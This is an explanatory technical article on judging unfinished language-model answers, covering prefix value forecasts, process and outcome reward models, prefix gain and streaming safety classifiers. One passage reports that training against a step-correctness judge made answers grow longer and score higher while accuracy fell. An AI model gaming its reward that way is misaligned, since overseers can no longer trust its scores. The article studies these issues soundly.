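# Judging unfinished AI outputs when a good answer can start badly

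## Why a partial answer is hard to judge

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use a large language model, a computer program that produces text, to write their answers piece by piece, in order. People and other programs often judge an answer before it is complete. A user who watches the text appear forms an opinion after a line or two. A safety filter may scan each sentence as it arrives, and software that runs ten attempts at a mathematics problem may abandon some of them halfway. They are all judging a *prefix*, the part of the answer written so far. Any text the model might write after it is a *continuation*. A prefix is hard to judge because the complete answer may turn out better or worse than its beginning.

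### One token at a time

The pieces are *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In English most tokens match whole words, but other languages are split into smaller pieces. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software then draws one token using those probabilities, adds it to the text, and has the model repeat the calculation on the longer text. In the textbook's example, after "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. If the software draws "all", the next calculation includes that word and gives "the" a probability of 0.77. In symbols, token number *i* is drawn from the distribution P(wᵢ | w₍<ᵢ₎), the probability of each candidate given every token before it.

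Multiplying the two figures gives the chance that the phrase continues with "all the", which is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. In roughly two runs out of three, then, the same five words are followed by a different pair of tokens. Over a few hundred tokens, there are too many possible endings to count. Some are far more likely than others, but the prefix alone does not determine which one the user will get.

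As Jurafsky and Martin explain, each new token depends on the user's request and on the model's own earlier output, and GPT, Claude and Llama all work this way. A wrong number in the second line therefore becomes part of the input for the third. The model may build on that number or write a correction, but it cannot erase it. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* lists this as a limit of left-to-right models, which "cannot revise past tokens". Any correction has to come after the mistake, so a judge who stops reading before the correction sees only the mistake.

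Not all language models generate text from left to right. In *DiffusionGemma*, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) introduced an experimental Google model that generates whole blocks of text at once. It starts from 256 random tokens and refines them all together, so it can change any position until the block is done. Left-to-right models are still the most common, though, and misleading prefixes occur mostly with them.

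### What the judge has to go on

Someone judging a finished answer can compare the result with the correct one, see whether the model fixed an early slip, and check whether it did what the user asked. Someone judging a prefix, the part written so far, can do none of this and can only grade the existing text or forecast the rest. A good forecast requires some knowledge of the model as well as the text, because one model may habitually recheck its arithmetic and another may never do so, yet both can produce the same first three lines.

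How much of an answer a judge sees, and when, depends on how the answer is delivered. OpenAI's developer guide *Streaming responses* explains that, by default, the company's servers generate the entire answer before sending any of it. With *streaming*, they send each chunk as the model produces it, so the user can start reading at once. The guide's sample output is a joke that arrives almost word by word. Its first line is "Why don't scientists trust atoms?" and the punchline, after a line break, is that they make up everything. A judge who had only the first line might reasonably wonder whether the rest would be a muddled piece about physics. OpenAI warns that partial answers "may be more difficult to evaluate", and its own moderation scores, which rate text for harmful content, arrive only once the full output is available.

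Many models also write a *chain of thought*, step-by-step reasoning that comes before the final answer. This gives a judge something to check early, if the judge can read it. Outsiders often cannot. For example, Anthropic, which makes Claude, returns the model's reasoning to developers in encrypted "thinking blocks".

Other models do much of the judging. A *reward model* scores answers, and developers usually train it on pairs of finished answers, where a person or an AI has picked the better one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard design, which gives one score for the whole answer. The model often computes that score at the marker that ends the text, which an unfinished answer doesn't have yet. A *process reward model* instead gives a score at the end of each step in a chain of thought. Its training labels typically mark a step as correct, neutral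 or incorrect.

### Four answers that change direction

Some invented cases make the difficulty concrete.

A user asks what 17 chairs cost at 24 dollars each. The model writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 58, for a total of 398 dollars. It then corrects 17 × 4 to 68 and the total to 408. The final answer is right, but anyone who stopped reading at 398 saw a wrong product and a wrong total.

Another user asks how to get into a neighbour's email account. The answer opens with "Sure, here is how to get into the account", and a nervous filter might cut it off there. In the next sentence the model declines to help with an account that belongs to someone else, and offers advice on recovering the user's own password. A passage like this, in which the model turns a request down in its own words, is a *refusal*. (Developers also use the word for something quite different. Anthropic's *Handle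 streaming refusals* applies it as well to cases where a classifier, a program that sorts text into permitted and forbidden, steps in and ends the answer from outside.)

The third question is about the capital of Australia. The answer begins, "I'm not sure about this one. Sydney is the biggest city." Nothing in this opening is false, and it seems to be leading to the usual wrong answer, Sydney, but the full answer ends by naming Canberra.

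In the last case, a good start leads to a wrong answer. A user asks for the average speed of a round trip in which a driver travels 60 miles to a town at 30 miles an hour and returns at 60. The model correctly works out that the outward journey takes two hours and the return takes one. It then averages the two speeds and answers 45 miles an hour. The correct answer is 40, because the driver covers 120 miles in three hours. Everything the model wrote before averaging the speeds was correct and included every number it needed.

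### Quality so far and expected outcome

"Is this going well?" can refer to a partial answer's *quality so far* or its *expected outcome*. Quality so far is how good, correct or harmless the prefix is, regardless of what follows. Expected outcome is the average final score over the continuations a given model would write from that prefix.

Suppose the chairs answer is cut off at 398, and a finished answer scores one point for the right total and none for a wrong one. If the model that wrote it would go on to fix the multiplication in seven continuations out of ten, the expected outcome is 0.7. If a model that never rechecks its sums continued from the same words, the expected outcome would be 0. The quality so far is the same in both cases, because the prefix contains the same error (17 × 4 is not 58), and anyone who can multiply can grade it from the page. The expected outcome depends on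 both the prefix and the model, so it can't be determined from the prefix alone.

A single ending does not reveal a partial answer's expected outcome either. If the expected outcome is 0.7, about three in ten continuations still end with the wrong total. One such ending does not show that a judge who estimated 0.7 was mistaken, just as one dry afternoon does not refute a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain. Testing the judge takes many continuations or many prefixes.

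A flawless step checker would fail the start of the chairs answer and pass the start of the average speed answer. Both verdicts would be correct about the steps written so far but wrong as predictions, since only the chairs answer ended well. Lambert makes the general point that the labels for process reward models record whether a step is correct, which doesn't necessarily show whether the model is on the right path. For that, the field has a separate tool, the *value function*, which estimates the expected return from the current point onwards.

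The quality of a partial answer is often decent evidence of how it will end, because a model continues from what it has written and a false step often leads to a false result. This makes the two easy to confuse. The strength of that evidence varies with the model and the task, so it has to be measured. The Canberra answer is even harder to judge because its opening contains neither an error nor an answer. A judge may dislike its hesitant style, but it takes evidence about this model to know whether its hesitant openings tend to end in wrong answers.

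How to interpret a prefix's continuations also depends on where the prefix came from. In *prefilling*, a developer writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* gives the example of a multiple-choice question about the Latin for "ant", with the answer already begun as "The answer is (" so that the model only has to supply the letter. Claude models up to the 4.5 generation accept such requests, but newer ones reject them. An inserted prefix has an expected outcome like any other. If a researcher inserts the line with 17 × 4 = 58, the continuations will show how often the model recovers from that slip, but not how often it would make the slip unprompted. A model that would never make the slip itself might also handle it differently from one that often does.

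### What later text can and cannot undo

The false product in the chairs answer is a *repairable flaw*. Once the answer gives the corrected total, a reader who reaches the end has lost a few seconds. The opening of the email answer is also repairable, because "Sure, here is how" reveals no information.

If the model in that example instead set out three working steps for getting into the account and only then declined, its refusal could be just as firm, but a user who had read the steps would still have them.

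Whether the harm can be undone depends as much on how the answer is delivered as on what it says. If a company holds the answer back until it is complete, a filter can read the three steps and the refusal and withhold all of it. With streaming, the steps are on the screen before the refusal exists. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documents a real system that handles both kinds of delivery. Several Claude models run alongside safety classifiers that can end an answer partway through, and a developer can arrange for a second model to take over. On a streaming request, the text already sent remains, and the second model continues from it. On an ordinary request, the response leaves out the first model's partial text, and the second model answers without it. Where no second model takes over, Anthropic tells developers to discard whatever arrived before the cut, but a person reading along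 has already seen it.

A scorer that considers only how an answer ends would give full marks to one that provides three working steps of a harmful procedure and then politely refuses. An expected outcome calculated from such scores would be high for answers that had already done harm. If the user sees the text as it appears, the score has to count everything shown, so harm in the prefix limits the final score no matter how the answer continues. An arithmetic slip doesn't limit the score in this way, at least when only the final total counts.

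### Three uses of an early judgement

The first use is choosing among attempts. A program starts several answers to the same question and drops the weak ones early, which saves computing for the rest. This requires estimating which prefixes have the higher expected outcome. A rule that drops every attempt with a false step would discard the chairs answer and keep the one about average speed. That may be tolerable if other attempts also reach 408, but less so if the discarded attempt was the only one that would have reached it.

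When guiding generation, the program intervenes as the model writes. It might have the model propose several versions of the next sentence, keep the one the judge rates highest, and continue from there. The judge's errors then affect the rest of the text, because each chosen sentence becomes part of the prefix for the next. If the judge overrates confident openings, the program will keep choosing them and will drop, after one sentence, a hesitant answer that would have reached Canberra.

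The remaining use, stopping harm, calls for both kinds of judgement. Quality so far matters because the user may already be reading, and the forecast matters because a monitor does most good if it acts before the dangerous sentence. Cutting off the email answer at its first line would be a *false stop*, which means stopping an answer that would have ended well, and the user would lose the refusal and the password advice. Waiting for one more sentence does no harm if that sentence is the refusal, but if it is the first working step, the monitor has waited too long. The monitor has to decide from the same first line in both cases.

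## The expected outcome of a prefix

A forecast of how an unfinished answer will end has an exact definition. Call the prompt x, the first t tokens of the answer y≤t, and the score of a finished answer R(x, y). The expected outcome of the prefix is then

V(x, y≤t) = E[ R(x, y) | x, y≤t ]

E is the average over continuations, weighted by their probability. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, V is the chance that the final answer is right. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the value of incomplete text the same way, with a superscript on V for the model that writes the continuations.

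Before the model has written anything, V is its overall success rate on the prompt. Once the answer is complete, V equals the final score because there is nothing left to average over. In between, V can rise and fall many times, but it can't drift in a predictable direction.

### Why the forecast moves only on news

Suppose that in the answer about 17 chairs at 24 dollars each, when the model reaches 17 × 4, it writes the correct 68 nine times in ten and 58 once in ten. After 68, it gives the right total in 98% of continuations. After 58, it does so in 70%, because it often corrects the error. Just before the model writes the product, V is therefore 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.70, or 0.952. If the model writes 68, V rises by 0.028, and if it writes 58, V falls by 0.252. The fall is nine times as large as the rise but only a ninth as likely, so the expected change is zero.

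Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*. Any ideal forecast has it, because a forecaster who expects to be more optimistic after the next sentence already has a reason to be more optimistic now. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) proves the related result that fitting each forecast to the next by least squares, working backwards from the final score, makes every forecast equal to the expected final score.

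Text that was certain to appear therefore does not change V. If the model always adds up before it checks its work, then after writing 58 it is certain to write the total, 398. This total is a second wrong number, but V stays at 0.70. V next changes when the model either starts to correct itself or presents 398 as the final answer.

Real models can behave similarly. *PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that carry out household tasks, such as heating an egg, by typing one action per turn in a text simulation called ALFWorld. A program with full knowledge of the simulated house computes the shortest way to finish, which let the researchers find the first action that took a model farther from its goal. They found such a mistake in 72 failed runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When they replayed each run up to and including the mistake and let the model continue, it completed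 the task 8.2% of the time. When they rewound to just before the mistake and let the model choose again, it did no better, succeeding 6.9% of the time. The model had typically given the mistaken action a probability of 0.999, so it nearly always repeated the mistake.

Each of those actions was a clear error, and a step checker would have been right to mark it down. But the expected outcome barely changed because it was already low. Success was still possible at that point. When the researchers replaced the mistake with the best action, the same model succeeded in 59% of replays.

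### Three openings and a perfect judge

Even an ideal forecast can be a weak guide to how a single answer will end. Suppose a model begins its answers to some question in one of three ways:

| Opening | Share of answers | Ends well | Good endings per 1,000 answers | Bad endings per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 60% | 90% | 540 | 60 |
| Hesitant | 30% | 50% | 150 | 150 |
| Muddled | 10% | 30% | 30 | 70 |
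| All | 100% | 72% | 720 | 280 |

A perfect judge of the opening scores the three kinds 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. Comparing two variances shows how closely those scores track the outcomes. The variance of the outcome is 0.72 × 0.28, or 0.2016. The variance of the judge's scores around their average of 0.72 is 0.6 × 0.18² + 0.3 × 0.22² + 0.1 × 0.42², or 0.0516. The scores therefore explain about 26% of the variance in outcomes. The correlation between a perfect judge's scores and the outcomes is the square root of that share, or about 0.51, where 1 would mean that the scores predict every outcome exactly.

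No other way of scoring these openings gives a higher correlation. A developer who saw only the 0.51 might retrain the judge, but that wouldn't help because the opening holds no further information. Of the 280 bad endings, 210 follow a direct or hesitant start. From the openings alone, the perfect judge would pick the answer that ends well over one that ends badly in about 78% of pairs, guessing when the openings match.

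A longer prefix would help. Suppose the next sentence divides the hesitant answers into two equal groups, one of which ends well 90% of the time and the other 10%. The average across both groups is still 50%, as the martingale property requires, but a perfect judge reading that sentence would reach a correlation of about 0.70.

A fairer test of a judge is to group many prefixes by the score it gave them and count how many in each group end well. If about half of the prefixes scored 0.5 end well, and the other scores match their outcomes in the same way, the judge is calibrated, even if its scores correlate weakly with individual outcomes. A judge that gave every prefix 0.72 would also pass if 72% of them ended well, so it's worth checking that the scores separate the prefixes as far as the text allows.

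### Estimating the value by sampling continuations

The example gave the success rates, but nobody knows V for a real prefix, so researchers estimate it. They have the model finish the answer N times from the same prefix, with its usual randomness, and count the K continuations that end well. The result, K/N, is a *Monte Carlo* estimate, meaning one based on random samples. This method requires some way to grade the endings, which is why most of this work uses mathematics problems with known answers.

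The standard error of such an estimate, its typical error, is √(V(1 − V)/N). With eight continuations and a true value of 0.5, that is √(0.25/8), or about 0.18. Exactly four of the eight will end well only 27% of the time, and 29% of the time the estimate will be 0.25 or lower, or 0.75 or higher. Halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations, so 32 bring it down to about 0.09. Comparing two prefixes is harder because both estimates are noisy. With eight continuations each and true values near 0.5, the standard error of the difference is about 0.25.

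Success can still be possible after a count of zero. A prefix that succeeds one time in twenty will fail in all eight continuations about two times in three. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 full answers from a model for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. From every wrong answer, they kept the steps before the first error and sampled 32 continuations. On eight problems, the model had failed in all 32 full attempts but reached the right answer from at least one of these beginnings.

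The result suggests that correct first steps are worth keeping, but the second stage also included many more attempts. Thirty-two failed answers can supply up to 32 beginnings and 1,024 continuations. If the model solves a problem once in 500 tries on average, it would fail all 32 full attempts 94% of the time. Another 1,024 attempts would include at least one success 87% of the time, even if the saved beginnings didn't help. A fair comparison would give both stages the same number of attempts.

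### The same start, continued by different models

As with the chairs answer, the prospects of a flawed start depend on the model that continues it. For each of their 72 mistakes, He and colleagues replayed the run up to the mistake and let four versions of Qwen3-8B continue it eight times each, for 576 replays per version. The original model recovered in 48 replays, or 8%. A version trained with standard distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's guidance on its own attempts, recovered in 117, or 20%. A version trained to avoid such mistakes recovered in 264, or 46%, and one that had also practised the turns after a mistake recovered in 419, or 73%.

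All four versions started from the same 72 prefixes, but their average expected outcomes ranged from 0.08 to 0.73. A number such as "8% recoverable" therefore depends on both the prefixes and the model, and is not a property of the mistakes themselves.

Two teams can therefore label the same steps differently if they use different models to write the continuations. Further training can also make a forecast out of date. Nikulkov makes this point about reward models trained to approximate V, because their scores are based on continuations like those in the training data, while the model they evaluate keeps changing.

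### Inserted mistakes and self-made ones

A model can take many samples to make a particular mistake, so researchers who study how models recover from mistakes often write the flawed beginning themselves. If the model could have written exactly the same tokens, the expected outcome is the same whoever wrote them, because the model generates each token from the text so far.

The recovery *rate* can still be very different, because the two methods average over different prefixes. Suppose a model corrects 95% of arithmetic slips but only 10% of misread questions. A researcher who inserts arithmetic slips will report 95% recovery. If nine in ten of the model's own bad starts are misread questions and the rest are arithmetic slips, the model recovers from only 18.5% of its own bad starts. A model's own mistakes may also be harder for it to correct, because whatever led it to write a wrong step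 may lead it to accept that step on rereading.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested this on multiplication of four-digit numbers and on small Sudoku puzzles. They trained three models with between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters on worked solutions. They planted errors in a fifth of the solutions and followed each error with an admission of the mistake and the correct step. They then cut solutions off just after a first error and had the trained models continue. Some of these errors were planted, and others were unprompted mistakes by a sibling model trained only on clean solutions.

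On Sudoku, the trained version of Qwen2.5 detected 94% of the planted errors and 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, it detected 100% of the planted errors and corrected 99%, but it detected 78% of the natural errors and corrected only 40%. In a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the original wrong step.

Wu and colleagues used multiplication to test whether the gap arose because the planted errors were unrealistic. For each of 100 natural errors per model, they drew 10,000 planted errors at the same spot in the solution. In at least 95% of cases, one of the planted errors matched the natural one exactly. They conclude that the models' own errors depend on context in a way the planted ones did not. A planted error can land on a step where the model would easily have produced the correct result, whereas a natural error occurs where the model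 went wrong by itself. These were very small models trained on toy problems with planted errors, so the size of the gap may not carry over to larger models.

Text a model didn't write can also make recovery harder. In *SCOPE* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model continued wrong solutions begun by a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The researchers sorted these beginnings by *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a given model, in this case the larger one. The larger model recovered poorly from the beginnings with the highest perplexity, which the researchers attribute to the strange text disrupting its reasoning. Those beginnings may also have belonged to the hardest problems or contained the worst errors. Since inserted text made recovery easier in one experiment and apparently harder in the other, no standard correction can turn one kind of recovery rate into the other.

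### How much a prefix helps

A high V may say more about the problem than about the prefix. If a model solves an easy problem 95% of the time from scratch and 95% of the time from a given beginning, that beginning has contributed nothing. On a hard problem, a beginning that lifts the success rate from 5% to 40% has contributed a great deal, although its V is much lower. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, therefore measure *prefix gain*, which is the solve rate with the prefix minus the solve rate without it:

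g(x, p) = q(x, p) − q(x, ∅)

Here p is the prefix, ∅ is an empty prefix, and q is the chance that a given model solves the problem. In the three-opening example, the gains are +0.18, −0.22 and −0.42. Their average, weighted by how often each opening occurs, is zero. The average gain is always zero when a model continues its own prefixes, because its overall success rate is the weighted average of its success rates after each prefix. Prefixes from a stronger model can give a positive average gain.

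Zhou and colleagues collected 20,000 solutions to mathematics problems from seven models and cut each one at six points, from 10% to 90% of its length. Six small "student" models, averaging about 2 billion parameters, then wrote eight continuations from every prefix and eight solutions from scratch. On average, prefixes of correct solutions became more helpful as they grew longer. Short prefixes of wrong solutions had a gain near zero, and only longer ones did serious harm. A prefix that helped one student was more likely to help another of similar ability, as one would expect if a hint that a weak model needs gives a strong one no new information.

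The researchers turned these measurements into 280,000 comparisons between prefixes and used them to train a scoring model, the Prefix Utility Model. To test it, they had a program extend several partial solutions at once and keep the ones with the highest scores. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote the solutions and the program sampled four candidates at each stage, accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems was 57.4% with the Prefix Utility Model and 43.2% with a process reward model trained on step correctness. With 100 candidates per stage, accuracy rose to 73.6% with the Prefix Utility Model but fell to 23.0% with the process reward model. A larger pool is more likely to include a prefix that a flawed scoring model overrates.

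The difference also showed up in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on the scores its answers receive. When the judge's scores were the only reward, training with the Prefix Utility Model ended at 57.2% average accuracy, compared with 47.9% with the step-correctness model. With the step-correctness model, answers grew longer and earned high scores while accuracy dropped.

It is less clear that subtracting the baseline caused the improvement. Zhou and colleagues compare only prefixes of the same problem, so each student's baseline, its solve rate from scratch, is the same for both prefixes and cancels out. Their model therefore learns to rank prefixes by something close to V itself, averaged over six students after adjusting for differences in scale. The improvement probably comes more from using a mixed group of students, using comparisons instead of absolute scores, or removing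 comparisons on which the students disagreed. Subtracting the baseline would matter more when comparing prefixes from problems of different difficulty.

Averaging over students does not remove the dependence on the continuing model either. Giving more weight to the weaker students made the judge work better for Llama-3.1-8B, while favouring the stronger students made it work better for the larger Qwen2.5-32B. All of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer.

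### How far to trust a score

A judge may give a score of 0.5 because it has good evidence that half of the continuations end well, or because it has little evidence about how they will end. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a process reward model, BetaPRM, to distinguish these cases by giving two numbers for each step. The first, μ, is the predicted chance of success, and the second, κ, is a concentration that indicates how firmly the data support that prediction.

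The prediction μ and the concentration κ together describe a *Beta distribution*, a curve that shows how plausible each possible value of V is. Its spread is √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)). For a prediction of 0.7, a concentration of 4 gives a spread of about 0.20, so values of 0.5 or 0.9 are still quite plausible. A concentration of 50 narrows the spread to about 0.06.

The training data give the number of successes, K, among N = 16 continuations of each prefix. A standard process reward model learns to reproduce the fraction K/N as if it were the true value. BetaPRM instead learns to assign high probability to the observed count. If it predicts 0.7 with high concentration and only three of the 16 continuations succeed, the penalty is large. The penalty is smaller if the concentration is low. The model therefore minimizes its penalty by being confident only about the kinds of prefix whose counts it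 can predict well.

Li and colleagues tested BetaPRM on mathematics problems with images, where the judge picked one of 16 finished solutions. They built it on four base models and compared each version with a standard process reward model. BetaPRM raised average accuracy over four benchmarks by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points, while its ability to spot wrong steps stayed about the same.

A high concentration means that the estimate of V is reliable, but the ending may still be uncertain. The perfect judge of the three openings could be completely sure that a hesitant start succeeds half the time and not know how any one hesitant answer will end. Knowing an estimate's reliability still helps in deciding where to use more computation. Li and colleagues wrote a program that samples a few solutions and stops if the top solution's score minus an allowance for uncertainty is higher than every other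 solution's score plus a matching allowance. Otherwise it picks a strong alternative, returns to a weak or uncertain step, and samples new continuations from there. This method used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always writing 16 full solutions, and it slightly improved accuracy on all four benchmarks.

They also tried the program with a standard process reward model, using √(μ(1 − μ)) as the measure of uncertainty. That formula reflects only how uncertain the outcome is, so it is largest for any prefix scored 0.5, however good the evidence for that score. On the MathVision benchmark, with InternVL2.5-8B as the base model, this version reached 22.4% accuracy with 1.2 million tokens, while the version with learned reliability reached 26.0% with just under 1 million tokens. Some of that gap may come from better predictions of success, since the two judges were trained differently.

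## What reward models make of unfinished answers

The Prefix Utility Model and BetaPRM learned from sampled continuations, but most reward models learned from finished answers. Many programs still use these models on unfinished answers because the models are easy to obtain and return a score for any text. Researchers who have checked those scores report anything from chance-level to near-perfect agreement with the final score.

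### What the training loss leaves open

Each pair in the training data consists of a preferred answer, y⁺, and a rejected one, y⁻, to the same prompt x. The reward model r scores both, and the *Bradley-Terry model*, a 1952 method for ranking things by comparing them two at a time, turns the gap between the scores into a probability:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

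Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all the pairs:

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

If the preferred answer leads by two points, the loss is 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13.

The formula contains only the scores of the two finished answers. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model can therefore minimize the loss while giving a partial answer any score. Suppose the chairs answer, which reaches 408 after first writing 398, is paired with an answer that ends in a wrong total. One reward model scores the opening of the chairs answer, up to 398, at −5, and another scores it at +5. If both models give the finished answers 2 and 0, both have a loss of 0.13,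 so training favours neither model.

A reward model could score every unfinished answer as zero and every complete answer correctly. It would be perfect for choosing among finished answers but useless for guiding a language model while it is writing. A common way to guide generation is to add a multiple of the reward to the log-probability of each candidate token. Adding zero changes nothing, so until the last token the language model would write what it would have written without guidance.

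The theorem concerns what the loss allows, which may differ from what training produces. A reward model is usually a language model adapted to output a score, and the same network handles short and long texts, so what it learns about finished answers could carry over to unfinished ones. But the loss doesn't penalize the model if this doesn't happen, so two reward models that are equally accurate on finished answers can disagree about unfinished ones.

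The loss also does not set a zero point for the scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to one prompt does not change the gaps between them, so the loss stays the same. A score of 3 on one prompt and a 5 on another are therefore not strictly comparable, which matters for some of the measurements below.

### Conflicting measurements

Nikulkov trained standard reward models from seven base models on 90% of a set of about 80,000 answer pairs and tested them on the rest. The models scored the preferred answer higher in 83.9% to 93.5% of pairs when the answers were finished, and in 48.0% to 60.1% when he compared scores at the midpoint of each answer. Guessing would be right in 50% of pairs.

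The scores also changed sharply from token to token. In the reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, the average squared change from one token to the next was 9.2, and the average squared gap between the score at a token and the final score was 13.6. A single token thus moved the score almost as much as the whole rest of the answer did. An ideal forecast changes only in response to new information, and one token among hundreds seldom provides much.

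Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *TreeBoN*, tracked such scores sentence by sentence. In an explanation of statistical variance, the score fell by 6.1 points at a sentence that announced a formula and ended in a colon. It rose by 0.6 with the formula and by 4.1 when the answer began to define the symbols. In an answer about Python, a heading that wrongly described sets as immutable lowered the score by only 0.7. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the large drop reflects an abrupt introduction of the formula. A simpler explanation is that the text was scored as if it were finished, and an answer that stops at a colon is very poor. The drop makes little sense as a forecast of the full answer's quality, since a formula was almost certain to follow.

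Among several answers to a single prompt, the score of an answer's first third barely correlated with the score of the whole answer.

Two other papers found much closer agreement between the scores of unfinished and finished answers. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write five answers to each prompt in UltraFeedback, a large collection of user requests. They used the reward model ArmoRM to score the first 100 tokens of each answer and then the whole answer, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.81. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) divided answers of at most 128 tokens into blocks of 32. Across 50 prompts, the correlation between partial and final scores was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. The paper calls its judge a process reward model, but it is a small general-purpose model that learned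 from human preferences, not from labels on steps.

### How the same scores can look good and bad

Part of any correlation between a prefix's score and the final score requires no foresight, because the final score also covers the prefix. For example, a judge could score four equal blocks and add up the points, with no block's score predicting another's. The first block's points would still have a correlation of √(1/4), or 0.5, with the total, and the combined points for the first three would have a correlation of √(3/4), or about 0.87. Quamar and colleagues measured 0.51 after one block, which is almost exactly what this judge would produce.

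Whether that is a problem depends on what the final score measures. If readers value every paragraph, a good opening is part of a good answer, so a program is right to keep it. But crediting a neat opening can lead the program to keep an answer that turns out wrong when only the final total matters, as in the chairs problem.

The first words of an answer also seem to influence what follows. Wang and colleagues took a few opening tokens from a stronger model and let a weaker model finish the answer. The finished answers scored higher than the weaker model's own, even with fewer than ten borrowed tokens, which are too few to raise the score much by themselves. The researchers also made the weaker model's sampling less random when it continued these openings, so the borrowed tokens may not explain the whole improvement.

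Wang and colleagues note that an answer shorter than 100 tokens is identical to its own prefix, so the two get the same score. If a quarter of the answers were that short and their scores varied as much as the others', a correlation of 0.75 among the longer answers would produce 0.81 overall. Length limits can cause the opposite problem, where the "final" answer is itself unfinished. Quamar and colleagues stopped every answer at 128 tokens, so this probably affects some of their final scores. Both answers that Qiu and colleagues print sentence by sentence break off mid-sentence.

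Mixing prompts can have an even bigger effect on the correlation between partial and final scores. Answers to some prompts score high whatever the model writes, either because the prompt is easy or because of the arbitrary zero point, and this raises the partial and final scores together. Suppose that differences between prompts account for three quarters of the variance in scores and affect both scores equally. If the correlation among answers to the same prompt is only 0.24, the correlation over all prompts is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.24, or 0.81.

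If those scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.24 means that the answer with the higher partial score also gets the higher final score in about 58% of same-prompt pairs. A reward model could therefore have an overall correlation of 0.81 and still rank answers to the same prompt barely better than chance. The overall correlation doesn't show how accurately a program could use partial scores to choose among several answers to one question.

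Two of the experiments come close to testing this directly. In *Cascade Reward Sampling*, Li and colleagues found a strong correlation between partial and full scores on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Qiu and colleagues used the same 7-billion-parameter reward model and the same rule for choosing where to cut, but on answers to a single prompt, and found a very weak correlation. Mixing prompts would explain the difference, but the two teams also used different prompts and length limits, so it may not be the only cause.

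The score also depends on where the text is cut, as the sentence ending in a colon shows, and on how the software obtains the score. Nikulkov read the reward model's output at a token in the middle of a longer text, a position that standard training ignores. Other researchers cut the text and submitted it as a complete answer. If the software then adds the usual end marker, the reward model scores a short finished answer, which is much closer to its training data. That score may fairly reflect the quality so far, with a penalty for stopping abruptly, but it still does not predict how good the full answer would be.

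Reward models also differ in how they score unfinished answers. In Nikulkov's tests, the standard models with 14 and 32 billion parameters reached 60.1% on first halves, while the five smaller ones stayed between 48.0% and 52.3%. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, measured how quickly the gap between two answers' scores widens as the text gets longer. A 13-billion-parameter model reached 63% of its largest gap after 15 tokens, while a much smaller one needed 35 tokens to reach about the same percentage.

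The evidence suggests that standard reward models rank early prefixes of answers to the same prompt poorly, but do better as less of the answer remains. Computing the correlation separately for each of many prompts, excluding answers that ended before the cut, would show how poorly they rank them.

### Training on shortened pairs

The most direct repair is to include unfinished answers in the training. Rashid and colleagues take each pair, cut both answers to their first *i* tokens, and apply the usual loss:

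Lᵢ = −log σ(r(x, y⁺≤i) − r(x, y⁻≤i))

They do this for every length *i* and pad the shorter answer where the lengths differ. They give each beginning the label of its finished answer, so the beginning of the preferred answer counts as preferred. This means nobody has to judge the shortened answers, which people would find difficult.

Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, σ(r(p₁) − r(p₂)) equals the probability that an answer beginning with p₁ beats an answer beginning with p₂. If answers whose openings contain a certain slip win 30% of their comparisons with answers that open cleanly, the reward model should score the flawed openings ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85, relative to the clean ones.

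It differs from the expected outcome V in two ways. It predicts which answer people will prefer rather than the average final score, and it reflects the continuations in the training data, which may differ from those the model writing the answer would produce.

The lemma also needs an extra condition, because a single number per prefix cannot always reproduce the probabilities. Suppose a steady opening always leads to a final score of 0, a good opening to 1, and a risky opening to +4 or −4 equally often. The risky opening beats the steady one half the time, so a single number per prefix would have to score them equally, and the good opening would then beat both equally often. But the good opening beats the steady one 73% of the time and the risky one only 52%, so the trained scores can only approximate these probabilities.

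### When the better answer starts worse

Inherited labels can mark a bad opening as better than a good one. Suppose the chairs answer is paired with one that correctly writes 17 × 4 = 68 but then adds up wrongly and never notices. The chairs answer wins because it ends with 408. If both answers are cut just after the product and inherit their original labels, the training data contain a pair in which the opening with 58 is "preferred" to the opening with 68.

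That label is false as a statement about quality so far, but it is a legitimate single observation for a forecast, since this opening did lead to the better answer. Over thousands of comparisons between the same two openings, the one with the slip would usually lose, and the average would be correct. Real datasets, however, often have only one or a few pairs per prompt, so a reward model has to generalize from labels on openings that appear only once. It may learn that slips are harmless, or it may learn to favor a phrase that the winning openings happened to share.

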